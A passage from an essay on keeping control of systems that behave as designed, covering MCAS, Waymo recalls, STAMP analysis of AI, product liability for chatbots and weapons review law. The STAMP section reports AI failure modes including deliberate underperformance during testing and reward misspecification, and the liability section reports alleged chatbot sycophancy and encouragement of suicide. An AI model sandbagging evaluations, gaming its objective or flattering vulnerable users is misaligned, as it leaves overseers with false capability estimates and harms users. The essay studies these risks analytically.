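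If the board was right, the software behaved as designed when measured against its own detailed requirements, but the lander did not meet the system requirements, because the computer acted on a reading taken far above 12 metres. In STAMP's terms, the computer took a correct action at the wrong time because its process model was false. It had a stored record of a landing, although it had just used its own estimate of altitude to switch on the check. The engineers on Earth had also lost observability, because the lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not confirm its explanation.

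### The MCAS software of the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX handled differently from earlier 737s as it approached a stall, and without the software the plane would not have met certification rules on how the controls should feel. MCAS was designed to act when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. It would then lower the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilot corrected this with the trim switches and the measured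 angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS would act again. It read the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its final report of October 2019, traced the error to a faulty calibration at a repair shop. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain corrected it, and the cycle repeated more than twenty times before the crew lost control of the aircraft. The committee found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Because of those assumptions, Boeing had judged it acceptable to rely on a single sensor, and the design had met all certification requirements.

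MCAS therefore behaved as designed, but the aircraft as a whole did not. The sensor was faulty, and so was a warning that should have alerted pilots when the two sensors gave different readings. Boeing had intended every MAX to have this warning, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Ethiopian and US investigators later disagreed about why the sensor on Flight 302 had failed, though both accepted that MCAS had acted on the sensor's false reading.

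The pilots had some of the control they needed, since they could correct the stabiliser with switches on the control column and cut its electric power with two others. They lacked an accurate process model, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had issued instructions, and the crew did cut the power. However, the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. The flight data imply that they restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. This resembles an unstable system with a limited input, which a controller can recover only by acting early enough.

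The regulator's process model was out of date too. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on MCAS from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key certification engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the aircraft, later told the US Department of Transportation's inspector general that they had not known of the change.

### Hazards without a fault

The automotive standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including software that departs from its design. A newer standard, ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that remain when there is no such malfunction.

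Engineers applying ISO 21448 look for two kinds of weakness. An *insufficiency of specification* means the description of what the vehicle should do is incomplete or wrong, for example if it omits pedestrians who cross between junctions. A *performance insufficiency* means the technology is not capable enough, as when a working camera cannot make out a cyclist against a low sun. The low sun is a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. Engineers also sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They try to make the known hazardous ones safe and to discover the unknown ones through analysis and testing.

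Several freeway incidents involving the robotaxi company Waymo in 2026 seem to fit this standard. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes six incidents in Phoenix in April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributed these events to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. It restricted freeway driving, updated its software in June and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

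The incursions started again in the autumn. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, the recall notice for November lists at least eight between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued a software update on 6 November, and a few days later three of its cars entered lanes closed off with cones. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November. If this was the same event, it is unclear whether the update had reached those cars.

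On 6 November another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in this manoeuvre patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incursions had recurred despite earlier corrective actions (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions. On 19 November it filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The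 Same Day*, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other intersections where a person directs traffic.

The published statements contain little about the cause. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which he attributes to the DMV, though his link goes to the recall notice. The phrase describes what the cars did but doesn't explain why. Neither Waymo nor the regulators have publicly blamed a broken sensor or any other failed part. In an earlier recall, over cars that drove past stopped school buses, Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* that the sensors "remained fully functional".

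ISO 21448 therefore plausibly applies. A failure to recognise a closed lane is a performance insufficiency, and the wrong priorities in the spring could be an insufficiency of specification if engineers had set them by hand. But a programming error would fall under ISO 26262, and the public statements do not rule one out. Nobody outside Waymo can know whether the cars behaved as designed, although they plainly did not do what the company intended.

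Whether the Waymo cars were under control depends on which controller is meant. Waymo owns every car and could take the whole fleet off the freeways, which it did twice. The highway patrol could hold back human drivers by flashing lights and weaving, but this control action did not work on the Waymo, so the officer had to block it physically. The patrol's control over traffic had always relied on drivers understanding what a weaving patrol car meant.

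Shewhart's distinction applies to the dispute between Waymo and the DMV. Potter quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which amounts to blaming special causes. The department describes recurring incursions, which suggests a common cause in the driving system itself. To settle this, an analyst would need to know not only the number of incidents but also how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly, and whether the failure rate stayed steady from month to month.

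### Applying STAMP to AI systems

Barrett and colleagues analyze the simplest control structure that includes an AI system. A human controller, such as the staff of a company that provides an AI service, oversees a process that contains an AI. The controller can change the AI's instructions, add safeguards, replace the model or shut it down. For each part of the loop, the researchers ask how the AI's characteristics could make it fail, and they collect the answers in a table for safety staff to use as prompts.

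Many of the listed failures do not require the AI to depart from its training. In one, the controller believes that developers trained the AI to pursue X, but they rewarded a slightly different quantity and the tests could not reveal the difference. The AI then does what training reinforced, and the controller's process model is wrong. In another, the controller underestimates the AI's abilities, either because new ones have emerged or because the AI underperformed on purpose during testing, so the safeguards suit a weaker system than the one in use. The AI may also act faster than people can respond, like the pump that filled the tank before the valve could close.

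Other failures are entirely human. A company may see that it should take an AI offline but depend on it too heavily to do so. A government may relax its rules after a period without accidents, mistaking good luck for proof that the rules were unnecessary. Barrett and colleagues draw on Leveson's observation that control structures tend to decay as organisations grow complacent, well before any accident happens.

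The evidence that the method helps is still modest. Barrett and colleagues tried their table on one invented case, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to flag bomb threats in online chats, and found it easy to apply. They did not compare it with other methods or show that it finds hazards people would otherwise miss. They also left out systems with several interacting AIs, systems that improve themselves, and controllers that are themselves AIs. They write that it is an open question whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people.

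An accurate process model of a language model is also hard to get. An engineer can correct a worker's belief about a tank by measuring the tank, but developers cannot predict a language model's future behaviour by inspecting its weights, so they may not find out that they were wrong until it does something they didn't expect.

### Whether these are all requirements errors

Samuel's objection is similar to the view in safety engineering that each of these accidents is a requirements error, meaning that somebody failed to write down what the system had to do.

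Mars Polar Lander supports the objection almost completely, because a missing requirement explains nearly all of the loss. One more line in the software requirements, telling programmers to discard any contact signal received before the check began, would probably have prevented the shutdown that the board described. STAMP might have helped someone notice the omission in time, because an analyst using it would have had to ask what could make the engines stop too early.

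MCAS is a more mixed case. Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the readings from both sensors and lets the software act only once each time the angle gets too high. Boeing could have written these ordinary requirements at the start. The redesign also prevents MCAS from ever moving the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot overcome it by pulling on the control column. This is also a requirement, but it expresses a judgement that the pilots must be able to override the software. An engineer would have had to think about the pilots' control of the aircraft to notice that this requirement was missing, because nothing in MCAS's task calls for it.

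The objection is weaker in the Waymo case. By June 2026 at the latest, the company knew that its cars had to stay out of closed freeway lanes, and it had changed the software for that purpose. The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Waymo had the right requirement but had not made the cars meet it in every situation. A defender of the objection can fairly answer that the car as a whole did not conform to its requirement, so it does not belong among systems that behave as designed. But the case still shows, as the vibrating pump did, that people can have a correct requirement without having the means to enforce it.

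The company that depends too heavily on its AI has a different problem. It may have a written rule for when to shut the system down, managers who know the rule, and instruments that show when it applies. The managers may still not follow the rule if a shutdown would ruin the business. They lack the power to shut the system down, and they could get it only by preparing beforehand to do without the system, not by writing a better specification.

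## Product liability: products that are defective without malfunctioning

In product liability cases, the maker can often show that the product did exactly what its drawings or code specified. In most US states, this defeats only one of the three claims an injured person can bring. Someone suing over MCAS, for example, could argue that relying on a single sensor was a defect, without showing that the software had failed.

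### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "restatements" that set out US case law in the form of a code. Courts may adopt them but don't have to. The institute approved its restatement on product liability in May 1997, with an introduction to the text by Henderson (1997), in *Restatement Third, Torts*, who had helped to draft it. Section 2 lists three kinds of defect:

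- A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.
- It has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.
- It has *inadequate instructions or warnings* if reasonable ones could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

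According to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, courts have widely adopted these categories.

Conformance to the design rebuts only a claim of a manufacturing defect. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had not required the driver to prove that his truck deviated from Ford's specifications or planned output. A driver who claims a design defect doesn't have to prove such a deviation. If the design is at fault, proof that the factory followed it exactly shows that every truck in the line has the same fault.

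The "intended design" of a learned system is less obvious. If it is the finished set of weights, every copy of a language model matches it, and a manufacturing defect could hardly occur except through a corrupted file. If it is the behaviour the developer publicly promised, a model that behaves differently departs from its intended design, and the developer would be liable however careful it had been. Courts usually compare the unit that caused the harm with others from the same product line, which favours the first reading. Claims against AI developers are therefore more likely to allege defective design or inadequate warnings.

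### Two tests for a design

Courts judge designs mainly by two tests. Under the *consumer-expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility* test, a design is defective if the danger outweighs the burden of avoiding it, including any loss of usefulness.

The 1997 restatement uses a version of risk-utility in which the plaintiff generally has to show a reasonable alternative design, a requirement CALI describes as controversial. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court declined to adopt the restatement and let plaintiffs use either test. California has also allowed both since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once a plaintiff in California shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its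 risks.

Suppose a company sells 100,000 robot lawnmowers that stop their blades when the bumper hits something firm. All of them work as specified, but the bumper does not always detect a small child lying in long grass. Over the life of the product, 40 people suffer injuries that cost an average of $50,000 each, for a total of $2 million, or $20 per mower. A heat sensor would have prevented three quarters of the injuries, saving $15 per mower. If the sensor costs $8, the design without it fails the risk-utility test, provided the company could have foreseen the accidents. If the sensor costs $25, the design passes. Real courts also weigh factors other than money, and juries rarely see the calculation set out this clearly.

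Under the consumer-expectations test, the price of the sensor matters much less. If the box shows a family having a picnic while the mower works around them, an ordinary buyer would expect it to stop for a child, and the design is defective even if the sensor costs $25. But an obviously dangerous product might pass this test because nobody expects it to be safe. A mower with a fully exposed blade could pass, for example, yet fail the risk-utility test because it lacks a $2 guard.

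Suppose the mower's software also adjusts its own settings to finish the lawn sooner, and over a summer one mower learns to treat a light touch on the bumper as tall grass. It does finish sooner, which was its objective, and no part has failed. When it injures someone, the company says that no engineer foresaw this.

Under the restatement, the result may depend on how the court describes the risk. Probably nobody foresaw that this mower would learn to ignore light touches. But an engineer could easily have foreseen that a mower able to change its own safety settings might change them for the worse, and keeping those settings fixed looks like a reasonable alternative design. The description matters because nearly every maker of a learning machine would be excused if the court required foresight of the exact behaviour, and none would be if it required only foresight that something might go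 wrong. The maker's foresight matters less under the consumer-expectations test, which depends on what the buyer could expect.

### The EU directive and the manufacturer's control

European law uses the word "control". The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

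Article 4 defines "manufacturer's control" in two ways. A manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorises or consents to changes to the product, such as a new component or a software update. It also has control if it can supply updates or upgrades, itself or through someone else, even if it has never supplied any. It does not need to know how the product will behave or whether an update would correct it.

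This definition affects which date a court uses when it assesses whether a product was defective. The court normally uses the date the product went on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, the court uses the date that control ended. A mower with no internet connection will usually leave its maker's control when the maker sells it. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers stays under the developer's control for as long as the service runs.

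Article 7 also requires courts to consider how any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale affects the product. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should therefore remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A preamble helps judges interpret a directive but does not itself create duties.

Article 11 lists the defences, and the manufacturer has to prove whichever one it relies on. Four of them bear on products that behave as designed:

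- The manufacturer never put the product on the market or into service.
- The defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market.
- The defect is due to compliance with legal requirements.
- The defect was undiscoverable, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on the market or while it was within the manufacturer's control.

The company that makes the learning mower would probably try the second defence first, since the mower was safe when it left the factory and became dangerous in the customer's garden. But this defence is not available under Article 11 when the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, or to a lack of updates that were needed for safety and within its control. If the company can update the mower, it cannot avoid liability by arguing that the mower changed after the sale. It may even be liable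 because it sent no update.

The undiscoverable-defect defence, also called the development-risk defence, remains available because the exception for software does not apply to it. It depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the manufacturer knew, so a company cannot benefit from neglecting its testing. The directive lets member states remove the defence, within limits. Germany, for example, has long held drug companies liable for side effects that nobody could have discovered.

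The preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour is in tension with the undiscoverable-defect defence. One way to reconcile them is to treat the ability to develop dangerous behaviour as the defect. The mower's maker may have had no means of discovering that a particular mower would learn to ignore light touches, but it could have discovered that nothing prevented the mower from learning this. The defence would then seldom help the makers of learning products, though it could often help them if a court treated the particular behaviour as the defect. The directive's text doesn't settle which reading is right.

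Proving a defect is also harder when nothing has visibly failed. Under Article 10, a court presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage, but a product that behaves as designed may show none. Claimants can instead ask the company to disclose its evidence. If technical complexity still makes proving the defect excessively difficult, and they can show that a defect is likely, the court must presume one unless the company rebuts it. These rules matter for language models because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and may not understand it either.

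The directive covers only death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property (except property used only for professional purposes), and the destruction or corruption of data (except data used for any professional purpose). Traders who lost money in the flash crash would therefore have had no claim under it, however badly the selling program was designed.

### Transposition by the member states

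EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. By August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, since updated). Hungary's law dates from 16 December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Another eight countries had published bills: Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden.

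Other countries were further behind in the middle of the year. *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Austria, Bulgaria and Estonia expected to advance their drafts in the autumn, and that France had set up a working group. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some of these parliaments may have acted since, but only three of the 27 countries had passed laws by August, so it was unlikely that all of them would meet the deadline.

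If a country misses the deadline for transposing the directive, injured people generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. They have to rely on the older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

In October 2025 California's governor signed AB 316, a law written by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

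The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, explains that the bill responds to a concern that learning systems can behave in ways neither developers nor users could foresee. Courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame to such systems. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the worry that nobody might be answerable for what such a machine does.

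AB 316 rules out only one of the defences that could create that gap. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316* still allows defendants to present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and to argue that somebody else was partly at fault. The maker of the learning mower could not argue in a Californian court that the mower is to blame because it taught itself to ignore light touches. The maker could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the mower would learn, or that the owner had removed the bumper.

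A supporter of AB 316, writing to the governor from the University of San Diego (2025), described the bill as clarifying what even its opponents agreed the law should be. That is mostly right, since a product cannot be sued. The law may matter more when a defendant argues that an independent act broke the causal chain between its conduct and the injury, a defense that sometimes succeeds when another person intervenes. AB 316 seems to prevent a company from treating its AI as that other person, though judges will have to distinguish this argument from ordinary evidence about causation.

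### Chatbots in court

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on chatbot characters in the company's app, Character.AI, and that the app's design was defective. She did not have to claim that the app had malfunctioned. The company arguably set out to build characters that keep a teenager talking.

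In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of the case. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she ruled that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

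The judge's distinction works well for a missing age check, which is a feature of the app. It is harder to apply to a language model's answers, because the harmful part is text, but that text comes from weights the developer trained. A future court could treat a reply that encourages a user's suicide as either expression or the output of a defective design.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, may test whether a chatbot can be defective without malfunctioning. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son Adam to kill himself and helped him plan it. They rely on California's consumer-expectations test, arguing that the chatbot failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages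 for self-harm while the conversations continued. If so, the company had some of the observability it needed but had not connected it to anything that would stop the chatbot. OpenAI denies liability and has attributed the harm partly to misuse and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT, arguments that AB 316 still allows.

In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated *Raine* with other suits, for a total of twelve, according to *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. More suits followed in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose father says philosophical conversations with the chatbot persuaded his son that life was not worth living. Lawyers in the case from Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that design defects let ChatGPT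 exploit users' vulnerabilities and make them dependent on it.

These claims are still allegations, and by October no court appeared to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is defective. Whether it is a product at all is also unsettled in California. In litigation over teenagers' use of social media, a California state court held that the platforms were not products for product liability purposes, but it let the negligence claims proceed. Negligence requires proof that the company was careless, so the company's foresight is again central to those claims.

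In another case, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Its defence centres on foresight. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what he planned. This argument is stronger than the general one that language models are unpredictable, because it concerns what a particular customer meant to do.

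Nine states have also sued OpenAI, eight of them on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They also object to some models' sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) as a way of building dependence.

Sycophancy could count as a design defect even in a model that meets its objective. Training on human preferences can encourage it, because people often prefer flattering answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model had become too agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It had not anticipated the effect on users, but it was able to withdraw the update within days.

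### Proposed rules for AI developers

Members of Congress and campaigners have proposed rules that differ in how much the developer's foresight matters. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would largely apply the restatement's test to AI. A claimant would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, promotes a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took every reasonable precaution. The bill would also stop them from shifting the cost to other companies by contract.

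The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of it on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasised safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

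The word "unintended" would make a developer's lack of intent, a common excuse, a condition of liability. A developer that showed it never wanted its model to break into another company's computers would be helping to prove the claim against it. But a rule that protects only third parties might not help users like Adam Raine, whose families would still have to rely on ordinary product liability or negligence.

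### Power without prediction

In product liability, the controller is usually the manufacturer, which controls the product's design, its release and often its updates. Under the EU directive, the controller can also be someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market, as a company might by retraining a model to remove its safeguards. The target is the safety that people are entitled to expect, which may be stricter than the manufacturer's specification. The controller has enough power over the product if it can supply an update.

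Under the EU definition, a manufacturer can be in control of a product whose behaviour it can't predict. Its knowledge matters instead to the undiscoverable-defect defence, which affects whether it has to pay. Shewhart would have said the learning mower was out of control, because nobody could state the limits within which its behaviour would vary. Kalman's test would have been whether the available updates could bring it to a safe state. Being able to send updates doesn't guarantee this, since Waymo could update its cars throughout 2026 and they still drove into closed lanes.

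The directive ties "control" to what a company can actually do, so the word means more than "responsibility". The maker of an offline mower loses the ability to change it, and the definition reflects that. The maker of a connected mower can change its software, limit its speed or switch it off, even if the company doesn't know what the mower has learned. These powers still fall well short of steering the mower.

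### Liability without foresight

Many people find it unfair to make a company pay for harm it could not have foreseen. Being careful means looking for dangers and guarding against them, so a company that has searched as well as anyone could seems to have met its moral obligations. Making it pay won't make it more careful about something nobody can know, and only turns it into an insurer for its customers.

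An old argument in US law for holding manufacturers liable is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the injured person is usually less able to bear it. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and guard against others recurring, while the public cannot. The manufacturer can also spread the cost of injuries over all its customers by including it in the price.

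The reply is stronger for learning systems, because the maker chose to sell an unpredictable product. The maker may not have been able to foresee the particular harm, but it could decide how long to test, whom to sell to, how much freedom to give the system and whether to keep a way to withdraw it. Liability gives it a reason to make these decisions carefully. This answers much of the complaint about fairness when unpredictability is a known property of the product, as it is with large language models. The reply is weaker when the danger comes from a kind of behaviour that nobody had reason to suspect, and weaker still if every new product counts as unpredictable. New drugs often have unknown side effects, yet US courts have generally not held their makers liable for risks that were unknowable at the time.

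Liability may also deter useful products. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI treats this as the best argument against strict liability and replies that developers would only be paying for the harm they cause. The reply is right about a product that does more harm than good. Suppose a system brings in $20 million for its developer and $5 million in benefits to everyone else, but causes $30 million in harm. Without liability, the developer sells it, and society loses $5 million. With strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million, so it keeps the system off the market.

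But suppose the same system brings everyone else $80 million in benefits. Society would gain $70 million from it, yet the developer would still lose $10 million and might not sell it. The developer could raise its price if most of the benefit went to its customers, but not if it went to people who never pay the developer, such as patients cured by a discovery that others made with the system. In such cases a subsidy might be better than an exemption from liability, because the developer would still have a reason to prevent harm.

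Strict liability also works only if the developer can pay. A company that owes more than it owns can go bankrupt, so liability beyond its assets gives it no extra reason for caution. The EU directive allows member states to compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money, when the liable company is insolvent. Victims may then get their money, but such a scheme does not by itself make other companies more careful.

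## Weapons review law: effects that can be anticipated and limited

The law of war requires states to review a weapon before anyone uses it. A weapon that works as designed can still fail the review if the people using it cannot anticipate its effects or keep them within legal limits.

### Article 36 reviews

Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, supplements the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the protection of people in war. Its Article 36 requires a weapons review from any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that binds it, would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. A state that buys a weapon abroad must review it, as must the state that developed it.

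Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol. The United States has not ratified it but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state examines its own weapons, usually in secret, and no international body checks the results.

A reviewer considers the normal or expected use of a weapon, not every possible misuse. A rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that a state must repeat the review if a modification changes how the weapon functions or what effects it has. This rule is hard to apply to a weapon that keeps learning, because the reviewer can only approve the version that exists at the time. If the weapon adjusts its choice of targets after every mission, the review may be out of date after the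 first mission.

### Weapons that nobody can aim or limit

Customary international law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed, prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These are weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A military objective is, roughly, an object that contributes to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage.

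In the winter of 1944–45, Japan released about 9,000 balloons carrying bombs, relying on the wind to take them across the Pacific to North America. A balloon that worked perfectly stayed aloft for days and then dropped its bombs wherever it happened to be. Repairs or better manufacturing would not have allowed anyone to aim it.

A separate rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which people can carry out even with a lawful weapon. Suppose a drone strikes trucks of one model and never mistakes another vehicle for it. On one road, enemy soldiers are driving 8 of these trucks and fleeing civilians are driving 40. The drone identifies all 48 correctly, yet five out of six of its strikes would hit civilians. A better camera wouldn't help, because the fault lies in the target profile, the general description that triggers a strike. A reviewer might still approve the drone for use in an empty desert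 where only the army drives such trucks, and a commander who sent it over the road instead would be the one breaking the law.

Under these rules, the commander or other person who uses the weapon must control its effects. The law, not the manufacturer's specification, sets the limits on those effects. The user therefore needs to know enough to anticipate the effects and have some means of confining them.

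### The one-hour rule for drifting mines

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 set a rule of this kind for automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had drifted loose and kept sinking ships after the war ended. The convention prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose.

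The convention limited where and when a mine could explode. It did not require a mine to distinguish a battleship from a fishing boat, which no mine of the time could do. In a current of 2 knots, a drifting mine travels at most 2 nautical miles in an hour, so it stays within a circle of about 13 square nautical miles. The person laying it can look for merchant ships inside that circle or close enough to enter it. If the mine stays live for a week, it can drift up to 336 nautical miles, and nobody can predict what ships it might meet.

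The one-hour limit is itself part of a specification, as Samuel, who blamed such harms on what people put into the machine, could point out. But the drafters chose it by asking how long a mine could safely stay active once the person who laid it no longer controlled it.

A 1980 protocol also restricted the use of landmines, and an amended version in 1996 added requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states decided that this was not enough to protect civilians, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The ICRC regards mines that explode on contact as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since a person puts them in place but does not choose whom they hit.

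### The Red Cross argument

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. The weapon may use AI, but it need not. Its argument that some of these weapons are already unlawful has four steps:

1. People, not machines, have to judge whether an attack is lawful, and the answer depends on the circumstances.
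2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Before activating it, the user must therefore judge every strike it might make, over the whole area and period of its operation, allowing for foreseeable changes.
3. To do this, the user has to be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do. Opaque systems can prevent this, and so can systems that change how they function after an attack has begun.
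4. A user who can't anticipate the weapon's effects can't direct it at a specific military objective or limit those effects. Using it is like firing blind, so it is indiscriminate by nature.

In this argument, the user may be able to switch the weapon on and off, and the weapon may do exactly what its software specifies, but the user lacks knowledge. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has a similar lack.

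Some lawyers reject the first step. They argue that legality depends on whether a weapon attacks lawful targets, not on how much human judgement went into choosing them. The second step is open to an objection from the other side. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target attaches to the actual person or object, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* gives the example of rocket launchers. They are always military objectives, but a commander who knows this still doesn't know whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van.

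If Sari is right, even a careful judgement at activation is not enough, and a person or the machine has to do the rest of the checking later. The ICRC partly allows for this by calling for users to be able to supervise a weapon and deactivate it in time, and for weapons that users cannot control in this way to destroy or neutralise themselves. It also argues that a weapon's speed does not excuse users from taking feasible precautions, so a commander may have to choose a slower weapon that a person can stop.

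The third step combines prediction and explanation, but engineers can sometimes predict a system's errors without being able to explain them. Suppose they show an opaque recognition program 100,000 pictures of civilian vehicles from the region where it will operate, and it mistakes 20 of them for tanks. Nobody can explain the mistakes, but the engineers can estimate how often they will occur, which is roughly what Shewhart asked of a controlled process. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That wording leaves it unclear whether good predictions without an explanation would be enough.

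In war, though, an enemy tries to make the old test results useless. The ICRC notes that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. An enemy who discovers what the program mistakes for a tank can create that pattern. Engineers are more likely to anticipate this if they understand why the mistakes happen than if they know only the error rate. If the program changes during the attack, even good test results apply only to an earlier version of it.

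The ICRC also distinguishes the reliability of a weapon from the predictability of its effects. Reliability is how consistently the weapon functions as intended, and predictability is how well its user can say what will happen in a particular setting. The drone over the road is perfectly reliable, but its effects are unpredictable to a commander who does not know who is driving the trucks. A type of artillery shell that fails to explode 5% of the time is less reliable, but its effects may be easier to predict.

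### Artillery and swarms

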